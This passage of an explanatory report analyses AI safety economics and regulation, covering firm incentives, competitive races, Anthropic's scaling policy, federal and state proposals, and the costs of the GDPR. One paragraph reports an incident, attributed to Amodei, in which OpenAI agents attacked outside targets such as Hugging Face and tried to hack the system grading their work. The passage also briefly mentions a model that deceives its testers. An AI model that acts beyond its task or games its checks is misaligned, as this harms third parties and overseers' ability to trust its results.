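A minimum standard for the finished product makes it safer if the standard is above what the firms would do anyway, and otherwise has no effect. If a regulator required 1,000 units in the example, accident costs would fall by another 28%, but each agency would spend $49,000 more on training and save less than that as a result. If the standard were strict enough, firms might stop using the model, or the provider might leave the market. Tsoy assumes that the regulator can enforce the rule perfectly.

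A moderate standard requiring the provider to supply 3,900 units would raise the industry's total profit, because it would bring about the training that separate bargaining prevents. The agencies would be better off, but the provider would be worse off. The finished product would be no safer, because the agencies would cut back their own training.

Making the provider liable changes these results only if the liability is new. If a court moves part of an agency's existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fee to cover it, and both safety and profits stay the same.

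New liability makes someone in the supply chain pay for harm that none of them paid for before. Companies then gain more from each accident they prevent, so they train more, but their business also becomes less profitable, which gives them less reason to invest in it. Suppose the new liability raises avoidable accident costs by 50% and cuts the margin on which sales depend by 10%. The combined effect is 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, and with β = 0.5 the companies buy about 22% more safety data. If avoidable costs rise by 25% and the margin falls by 40%, the combined effect is 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, and they buy about 17% less. New liability therefore improves safety when training can prevent most of the harm, but otherwise it can reduce safety.

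The model shows that profit can pay for a good deal of safety, but Tsoy did not estimate its numbers from real companies' data. It also assumes that AI doesn't let one firm drive the others out of business, and that more safety data never makes a model less useful. Most importantly, Tsoy excludes catastrophes. The formula describes frequent, fairly small errors that become steadily rarer with training, and nothing suggests that the risk of a disaster would fall in the same way.

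### Harm to people who are not customers

Polinsky and Shavell are sceptical of product liability because they think market pressure and safety regulations already do much to make products safer. But they make an exception for harm to people who aren't the company's customers, such as fishermen who lose their catch to an oil spill. The case for making the company liable is stronger there because these victims can't put pressure on it by refusing to buy its products.

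If the chainsaw guard protected only bystanders, a purely self-interested buyer would not pay $25 for it, even if it prevented $100 of injuries. AI developers face the same problem with many of the dangers that worry them most. A bank that buys a coding assistant has little reason to pay extra for safeguards that stop someone else from using the same model to attack a hospital.

The line between customers and strangers isn't always clear. Goldberg and Zipursky make this objection in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), a reply to Polinsky and Shavell, as reported in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015). A traveller who gets bad advice from a travel agency's chatbot has bought nothing from the company that made the model, but can still complain to the agency and book elsewhere. Market pressure can therefore protect some people who never deal with the developer, but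 not all of them.

### Whether the same safeguards protect both

Defenders of the market argument reply that companies can't easily separate the two kinds of safety. According to Kahn, many business customers believe that Claude is harder to push past its limits, whether users want bioweapon instructions, hate speech or a company's secrets. The same filters check for all of these. Businesses also care about research into whether models follow instructions and why they produce the answers they do. Tsoy's list of what safety training can improve includes refusing both to give unqualified advice and to help with misconduct.

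The reply is most convincing for agents that do things nobody asked them to do. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Customers wouldn't want such an agent either, because they couldn't trust it to do its job, so training agents to stay within their instructions protects customers as well as outsiders.

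But shared methods don't guarantee enough protection. A firm stops paying for training when the next unit costs more than it saves the firm, regardless of how much it would save everyone else. Suppose each of the travel agencies' accidents also cost outsiders nine times what it cost the agency, and training prevented both losses equally well. An agency that had to pay for both would buy about 2,400 units of data instead of 510. Customers' demand would still give outsiders some protection, but only about a fifth of the training that their losses would justify. Amodei has a similar worry about the agents. They did minimal damage, but he thinks more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe.

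Some safeguards hardly overlap with what customers want. Tsoy extends the model to several safety properties, each with its own training data, and finds that companies decide how much to invest in each one separately. This implies that companies spend nothing on preventing a kind of failure that doesn't harm buyers. Kahn reports that Anthropic removes papers on potentially dangerous viruses from Claude's training data and employs a team to investigate suspicious users. Neither precaution does much for a customer who wants working software.

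The argument that safer products earn more is weakest when the customer intends harm. State-backed hackers used Anthropic's coding agent in 2025, and every improvement in how well it followed instructions could have made it more useful to them.

Daniela Amodei identified a newer conflict over when to release a model. Anthropic had held back a "Mythos"-class model because people might use it for cyberattacks, and it wanted others to fix vulnerable software first. Customers stood to benefit from those repairs because attackers might target them too. But each customer still wanted the model immediately, and Amodei admitted that refusing them was uncomfortable. She justified the decision by citing the company's mission and did not claim that customers would reward Anthropic for the delay.

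## The argument that competition punishes caution

People who hold the third position doubt that the market rewards caution enough. They argue that a developer that spends three extra months on testing loses customers, and then investors, to rivals that don't. On this view, no company can be very cautious and stay competitive until a rule forces its rivals to be equally cautious.

Company heads and some of their critics agree that competition punishes caution. On November 30, 2026, Amodei published an essay asking Congress to regulate frontier developers, and within hours OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on AI. VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei's reason in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026): "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

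Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, made a similar case from outside the industry in a 2024 Brookings article with Blair Levin. They called for an enforceable agreement on uniform safety standards, warning that without one, some companies would neglect safety for profit and leave the rest of society to bear the consequences. Wheeler returned to the subject in September 2026 with *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the race to the bottom as already under way and cites senior people who have resigned from frontier developers over safety.

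### A game with two companies

Two companies, A and B, are about to release competing models. Each can be careful and finish its safety tests before release, or be fast. The profits in this table are invented, with A's listed first.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| A is fast | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

If company B is careful, company A earns 6 by being careful and 8 by being fast. If B is fast, A earns 2 by being careful and 4 by being fast. A earns 2 more by being fast in both cases, so it doesn't have to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, so both are fast and earn 4 each, although they would have earned 6 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone don't solve it, because each company still earns 2 more by breaking its word.

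If the government fines each fast company 3, a fast company earns 5 against a careful rival and 1 against a fast one, while a careful company still earns 6 and 2. Both companies then choose to be careful, earn 6 each and never pay the fine. A company that cares only about profit could therefore sincerely want a law that restricts it.

A fine of 1 is too small to change either company's choice. Each still earns more by being fast, 7 rather than 6 if its rival is cautious and 3 rather than 2 if its rival is fast. Both companies therefore stay fast and earn 3 each instead of 4, with no gain in safety.

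The fine has to be more than 2, which is what a company gains from speed, and larger still if regulators miss some fast releases. If they catch only half, a fine of 3 costs a company 1.5 on average, which is less than it gains, so the fine would have to be more than 4.

The fine must also apply to every serious competitor. If it applies only to A, B stays fast. A then earns 1 if it is fast and 2 if it is careful, so it chooses to be careful, and B earns 8. This is why people debating American AI law keep bringing up China.

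This result depends on the 8 that a company earns by rushing against a careful rival. If customers and staff distrust a company that rushes, it might earn only 5. Two careful companies could then stay at 6 each without any fine, because neither would gain by rushing. But if either expected the other to rush, both would still rush. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a pressure that works in this direction. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. He also calls the race to the bottom "very real", so he seems to think both forces operate at once.

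Companies that compete for years can also punish each other for rushing. Suppose each stays careful until the other rushes, and then rushes in every later round. A company that rushes first gains 2 once and loses 2 in each later round, so it does at least as well by staying careful if it values the next round at least half as much as the current one. This works only if each company can see what the other did and there are later rounds. A developer that expects the first company with self-improving AI to win permanently has little reason to fear punishment.

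### Standards that backfire

A law can also fail because it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that are partners instead of rivals. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it to a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies. They then agree on how to split the revenue, the developer invests in safety, and the specialist invests further in it.

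In the simplest version, the product's only feature is its safety, and their profits are

developer: δrs₁ − c₀s₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rs₁ − c₁(s₁ − s₀)²

Here s₀ is the safety of the general model and s₁ is the safety of the finished product. Each unit of safety in the finished product brings in revenue r, of which the developer receives a share δ. The cost of safety work depends on c₀ and c₁ and rises with the square of the amount done, so each extra unit costs more than the last.

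With invented values of r = 4, an even split, and c₀ = c₁ = 1, each company adds 1 unit of safety, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The finished product has a safety level of 2, and each company earns 2 × 2 − 1² = 3.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 1.6 and asks nothing of the developer. The product's safety is already 2, but the developer can now invest nothing and leave all the work to the specialist, which lowers safety to 1.6. The developer then earns 2 × 1.6 = 3.2, more than the 3 it earned before. The specialist earns only 3.2 − 1.6² = 0.64, but it complies because that is better than giving up the business.

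Without the rule, a developer that invested nothing would have earned only 2, because the specialist would have stopped at a safety level of 1. The rule guarantees the developer a reasonably safe product that someone else pays for. In this example, a minimum below 1.5 would change nothing, because the developer would do better by investing as before. A minimum of 3 would raise safety, but the developer would contribute just enough to keep the specialist in business and would take nearly all the profit.

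Suppose the regulator instead requires a safety level of 2 from the developer and 4 from the finished product. Each company adds 2 units and earns 2 × 4 − 2² = 4. Safety doubles, and both companies earn more than they would with no rule. They could not reach this result separately, because each pays the full cost of its safety work but receives only half the revenue that work brings in. The two standards act as a commitment device, since each company can invest knowing that the other must too. A standard of 2 for the developer alone would raise safety only to 3 and cut the developer's profit to 2.

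Laufer and colleagues show that weak rules backfire in a wide range of cases, as long as the developer would have invested something without the rule and the specialist makes a profit. They also simulate one developer and three specialists, each in a different field, where safety matters as well as performance. A rule that bound only the specialists made the product less safe in two of the three fields and lowered total safety.

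Tsoy's model doesn't produce this effect because its firms make up for what the provider leaves out, as long as they do some of the training themselves. In the 2025 model, the specialist adds a fixed amount to whatever it receives, so the product gets worse when the developer does less. Timing also matters, because Tsoy's provider invests before negotiating its fee and earns less if it has invested too little, while the developer in the 2025 model already knows its share when it invests.

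Which model fits better probably depends on the danger. A travel agency can teach its chatbot the law on cancellations, but it would have trouble repairing an AI model that deceives its testers. For faults like that, a weak law that covers only the companies using AI could do harm. Both economic models also leave out much of the political problem. In the simple version above, safety always brings in revenue, and the regulator always catches companies that fall short.

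### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a well-documented case of a company loosening a restraint because of what its rivals might do. The first version, from September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would need. GovAI, a research organisation, says in its review of the policy, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

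Over the next two years, Anthropic kept the promise but relaxed some of the details. In October 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a broader case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. It also allowed up to six months of accumulated improvements between full assessments, instead of three. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time its models reached the level below. In May 2025 it decided that the security required at the third level did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic defended these changes as lessons from experience, and some may well have been improvements.

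Anthropic dropped the promise on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company planned to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following unilaterally. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that with AI advancing so quickly, unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

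Anthropic claimed that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. This goes further than the two-company game, in which a careful company loses only money. The claim would be true only if Anthropic's rivals were more dangerous than Anthropic and its presence at the frontier did enough good to outweigh the risk from its own models. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of either condition. It also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before anyone could see whether keeping it would do as much harm as it expected.

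On December 2, 2026, the current version was still 3.4, which took effect in July. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes promises for three situations:

1. Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will have one very soon, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
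2. Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will match or exceed their safety and will delay until it can.
3. A competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt for a similar cost. Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

Roughly, "highly capable" means that AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that it has probably helped double the pace of AI progress.

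The second promise could change the two-company game. If A convincingly promises to be careful whenever B is, B can no longer earn 8. B earns 6 by being careful and 4 by being fast, so it chooses to be careful. But this works only if A can observe what B does, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. The promise also requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive rival is enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic's board can also still amend the policy after consulting the company's trust.

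None of the three covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. In that situation, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. But it has agreed that if industry-wide risk is high and it goes ahead partly because rivals would create similar risks anyway, it must report how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. If that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report, a decision normally made by the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

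### What Amodei wants the law to require

Anthropic's prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it, likewise makes any slowdown conditional on the rest of the industry. The laws that Amodei proposed in November would remove that condition. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes much of the proposal, which has five parts:

1. A developer would have to assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and it would have to disclose serious incidents involving that model.
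2. Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, would test frontier models.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
4. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. The law would pace progress itself, by blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

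The government could also block releases, training and internal use that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

In October, Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill with a narrower test. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the draft would have let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised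 to revise the bill. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, attacked the November plan for a different reason, calling it regulatory capture.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period on its own. The gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants for everyone suggests roughly how much more cautious he thinks a company can be when its rivals must wait too. Lifland estimates that following the 14-day rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the longer wait would delay it by about two months. Both figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

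Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The group supports the first three duties and likes the idea of a waiting period, but doubts a national law can do enough. It thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. It would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, it would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

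Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz thinks America has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. They agree that a developer can't safely ignore its competitors, but disagree about which competitors a workable rule has to cover.

### The Altman and Brockman memo

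In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They credit commercial competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, but they want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

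*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that careful companies will fall behind without shared rules. OpenAI says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". It suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do.

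However, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Their proposal describes the outcome in which both companies earn 6 but leaves out the fine that would keep them there. Agreement would also be hard to reach. Altman recently took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will soon find out how difficult it is to get every frontier developer to accept one. A private agreement to slow down could also raise problems under competition law, as Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* points out.

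### Whether competition is an excuse

Critics reply that the people asking for limits could slow down themselves. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) wrote, "If only there was someone who could do something about it." Anthropic has the cash to wait out a short delay, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that its shares rose when it announced one in November. The rise counts against the claim that investors always punish caution, although one day's trading proves little.

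Critics can also draw on Amodei's own theory. He concedes that a company can encourage others to be careful even when it isn't in the lead, though less strongly. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic doesn't have to race for first place to set an example, and adds that its racing encourages everyone else to race.

The companies' best answer is that they can tolerate short delays because such delays change so little. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks while its other research continued. In Lifland's model, that delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. A slowdown long enough to matter would last months or years, during which a company slowing down alone might lose its customers and best researchers to rivals that kept going. Anthropic's six-week delay is therefore weak evidence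 that it could tolerate a two-year one.

But companies sometimes use this answer to justify more than it supports. Competition is a much better excuse for refusing a long pause than for skipping precautions such as risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators. The game offers only two choices, while real companies can choose how careful to be. A developer that takes these precautions may have to spend money and give up some secrecy, but it needn't lose the lead. Anthropic already does some of this without a law requiring it.

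Outsiders can also judge a company by how it responds when lawmakers offer to bind its rivals. A company that sincerely wants to escape the dilemma should accept inspections and a penalty large enough to change its own behaviour. Anthropic's October draft counts against it on this test, and Amodei's broader November proposal counts in its favour. OpenAI's memo leaves out the terms needed to apply the test. Anthropic has said it will produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

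## The argument that regulation is the greater threat, and what regulation costs

Company heads who ask Congress to restrict their rivals assume it would write a good law. People who hold the fourth position expect a law that would burden small companies most, help China catch up and duplicate lawsuits that already punish harm.

### The case against new rules

David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, objects mainly that regulation would be harder on small companies than on large ones. In a reply to Amodei's November proposals, which VandeHei and Allen quote, he called the requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Fixed costs stay the same however much a company sells, so OpenAI can spread a compliance officer's salary over tens of billions of dollars of revenue, while a ten-person startup has to pay it out of its first funding round. Sacks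 added that a frontier developer usually has to assess one family of models, whereas ordinary businesses now build large numbers of small custom ones.

Sacks also thinks existing law is sufficient. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told the two companies to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for anything in return. He objected to a waiver from competition law, which he said would let them "form a cartel", and to an approval process that would replace product liability. He argued that lawsuits and market pressure already discipline the companies.

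In November 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the Financial Times that China would win the AI race, citing its cheap energy and the prospect of fifty different sets of American state rules. He softened the prediction within hours. President Trump makes the same complaint about state rules. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

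Others object specifically to licensing, which would require a company to get a permit before training or releasing a powerful model. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licences would concentrate the technology in a few companies and governments, and that this concentration is itself one of the main dangers of AI.

The argument about China has some support from AI companies. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that tighter Western rules could let competitors in less regulated regions grow faster, as Zhou (2026) notes in *The China Clause*. But how much a rule helps Chinese developers depends on what it controls. A law about models sold in California also applies to Chinese models sold there, whereas a law that slows training affects only developers within its reach, so it could help Chinese ones. China has rules of its own, and since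 2023 its government has required security assessments for many public chatbots.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained that liability works well when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, which is probably true of frontier developers. It works badly when victims can't identify who harmed them or when the damage exceeds what the company could pay. A startup worth $50 million that causes $10 billion of damage can lose only $50 million, while Anthropic, worth about $2 trillion, has far more to lose. So liability alone is weakest against the small companies that Sacks most wants to spare.

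The European Union is nevertheless moving towards more liability. From December 9, 2026, its rules treat software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was negligent. Constantin presents this as the choice that Sacks recommends, but in Europe it adds to the AI Act rather than replacing it.

### How a company can profit from a rule that binds it

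Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), where he argued that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. One of his examples was the American board that licensed airlines, which had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938.

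Regulation can come to favor large companies without anyone taking a bribe. Lawmakers who don't understand a technology ask the people who do, and those people mostly work for the largest companies. They describe the precautions their companies already take, and the law then requires every company to take them.

A large developer might gain from regulation that drives smaller competitors out of business. If a new rule cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion of annual revenue would pay 0.2% of it, while a startup with $50 million would pay 40%. If twenty such startups closed, their competitors could win $1 billion of annual revenue. A large company that won a third of that and kept 30 cents of each extra dollar would gain $100 million a year, which is $80 million more than the rule would cost it.

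The effect of a law therefore depends heavily on where it draws the line between large and small companies. In October, Sacks attacked Anthropic's draft bill, which would have counted any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier model. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that the bill would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley.

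Some arithmetic supports him on this point. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Reaching 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million. A well-funded startup can afford that, and the price falls as chips improve. A threshold fixed in a statute would cover smaller companies every year unless somebody kept raising it.

### The companies' reply

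The easiest reply is to exempt small companies by revenue as well as by computing power. California and New York already apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the startup in the example would pay nothing.

VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A law that exempts every small developer would not address that danger, but extending the law to cover it would strengthen Sacks's objection.

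Defenders also say that Anthropic means what it says. The journalists Newcomer and Dotan (2026) argue that its appeal for regulation is good marketing because it is sincere. Sincerity doesn't rule out regulatory capture, however, because a rule can favour the company that proposed it even if the company cared only about safety.

Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that the company's stance on safety could provoke "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. This suggests that Anthropic does not control its regulators, since a company that did would have little reason to fear them. But the evidence is weak, because lawyers put almost every imaginable risk into a prospectus.

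The capture theory fits paperwork best, because the expense is trivial for a large company. It fits Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days much less well. A startup that adapts somebody else's model would never have to wait, so the delay would mainly affect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those above the revenue threshold. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state's attorney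 general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes similar duties to publish a framework and a deadline of only 72 hours for reporting a critical incident. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to make large frontier developers pay for an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California, by contrast, relies mostly on developers to report on themselves.

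The EU's AI Act covers far more companies. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, summarise its training data and have a policy on copyright. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose "systemic risk", and their developers must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

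Another part of the Act regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. It applies to many ordinary businesses and has drawn most of the complaints about cost. The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three federal proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so a developer would have to comply with both the federal law and the state ones.

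The proposals differ in how much they would slow developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which is close to the licensing that critics fear. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when a model's unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

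### Paperwork and fines

The reporting duties in the state laws look cheap for the companies they cover. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked language models to estimate the work that an early version of the RAISE Act would require. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in later years. At an assumed $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to $562,000, or about 0.1% of the revenue of a company just over the threshold. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, and these leave out Illinois's audits, but the cost would have to be a hundred times higher to matter much to Anthropic.

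European estimates are higher relative to company size because they concern smaller businesses. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system, which the Act requires from makers of high-risk AI, would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of the Act, used figures from the same research in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021). It concluded that a business with €10 million in revenue could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system and lose 40% of its profit. It predicted a total cost to Europe of €31 billion over five years.

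Researchers who worked on the Commission's study objected that this total was far too high. Their cost figures applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be a small part of the market, and only to companies that weren't already doing any of the required work. Both sides were estimating the cost of a draft law that nobody had yet complied with. Still, they agreed that a company starting from nothing would face a fixed cost in the hundreds of thousands of euros, which is a serious sum for a business with 20 employees.

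Fines matter more to a frontier developer, but their size varies enormously. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, converts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue to about $67.8 billion a year. On that basis:

- The maximum RAISE fine for a first violation, $1 million, is about 0.0015% of annual revenue. Anthropic earns that much in less than eight minutes.
- The maximum EU fine of 3% is about $2 billion. That is more than four-fifths of the adjusted operating profit Anthropic reported for the quarter.

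A developer that thought only about money could treat the New York fine as a small fee, unless the state counted many separate violations. The maximum EU fine is too large to treat that way, because for a company of this size it is about 2,000 times the New York maximum.

### Delay and exclusion from a market

A rule that delays a product can cost a company more than one that imposes a fine, and the loss depends mostly on what customers do while they wait. Assuming a new model would bring in 20% of Anthropic's revenue, or $13.6 billion a year, a 60-day delay would postpone $2.2 billion of sales and a 90-day delay $3.3 billion.

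Anthropic would probably keep most of that money, because customers could continue using its older models. If it kept three-quarters, it would lose between $560 million and $840 million.

A pessimist would assume that new models cause all of Anthropic's growth. The company's revenue grew by about 47% between the second quarter and the third. If it would otherwise grow at the same rate again, and a 90-day delay stopped that growth, Anthropic would lose about $7.9 billion in revenue in one quarter. It would also start the following quarter from a lower base, and some of the customers it lost might never return.

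The low estimate is more plausible if the rule applies to every serious competitor, since customers then have no newer model to switch to, and the high one if Anthropic waits alone. Both estimates are for a delay in selling a model, while Amodei's proposed wait applies to using a model for AI research. Under his rule Anthropic could sell the new model from the first day, and the cost would come later, when the next model arrived late.

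Exclusion from a market would cost a developer even more. If Anthropic earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe (another invented figure), losing access for a year would cost it $13.6 billion, almost seven times the maximum fine. The Commission's power to restrict a model therefore probably influences a large developer more than its power to impose fines.

### What Europe's privacy law did to companies

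AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their long-run effects, so economists look to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It also applied to foreign companies with European customers, set fines as a share of worldwide revenue, and prompted the same warnings about small businesses.

Chen, Frey and Presidente studied the GDPR's effect on profits in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022). Using data from 61 countries and 34 industries, they compared companies more exposed to European customers with those less exposed, before and after the law took effect in 2018. This method removes the effects of anything that hit all companies in the same industry and country at the same time, such as a recession. The more exposed companies' profits fell by 8% on average and their sales by 2%.

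Because profits fell much more than sales, higher costs were probably a bigger problem than lost customers. Profits at small technology companies fell by almost twice the average, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected, as we would expect if Sacks is right about fixed costs.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examines competition among the outside vendors that websites use for advertising, visitor statistics and other services. Many of these vendors handle personal data. The study tracked the vendors of more than 27,000 popular websites. In the week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the sites' use of vendors for European visitors fell by 15%.

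The sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from vendors that used personal data, and Google and Facebook gained share. The two companies didn't need to write the law to benefit from it, because websites that cut vendors to reduce their legal risk had more reason to keep the best-known ones.

But by the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to roughly their earlier levels, although the change persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. A study that ended after a month would have made the law look much worse for competition than one that ran until December.

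The law also seems to have discouraged new products. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the law drove about a third of available apps out of the store and that the number of new apps then fell by half. Some of the apps that left were probably worthless or abused their users' data. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can know which of the missing ones would have succeeded.

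These studies are good evidence that a broad technology law can hurt small companies while sparing very large ones. They are much less relevant to laws like SB 53. The GDPR reached companies of all sizes because almost every business holds personal data, while SB 53 reserves its main duties for a few very large companies. The closest AI equivalent to the GDPR is the EU's rules for high-risk uses, and critics of those rules have better evidence than critics of the state laws on frontier models.

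The studies also measure the GDPR's costs but not its benefits. Better privacy may require lower profits, and a company that made money by misusing data should earn less under a privacy law. Critics who call the GDPR a mistake would have to show that Europeans valued the protection less than it cost.

### What share prices can show

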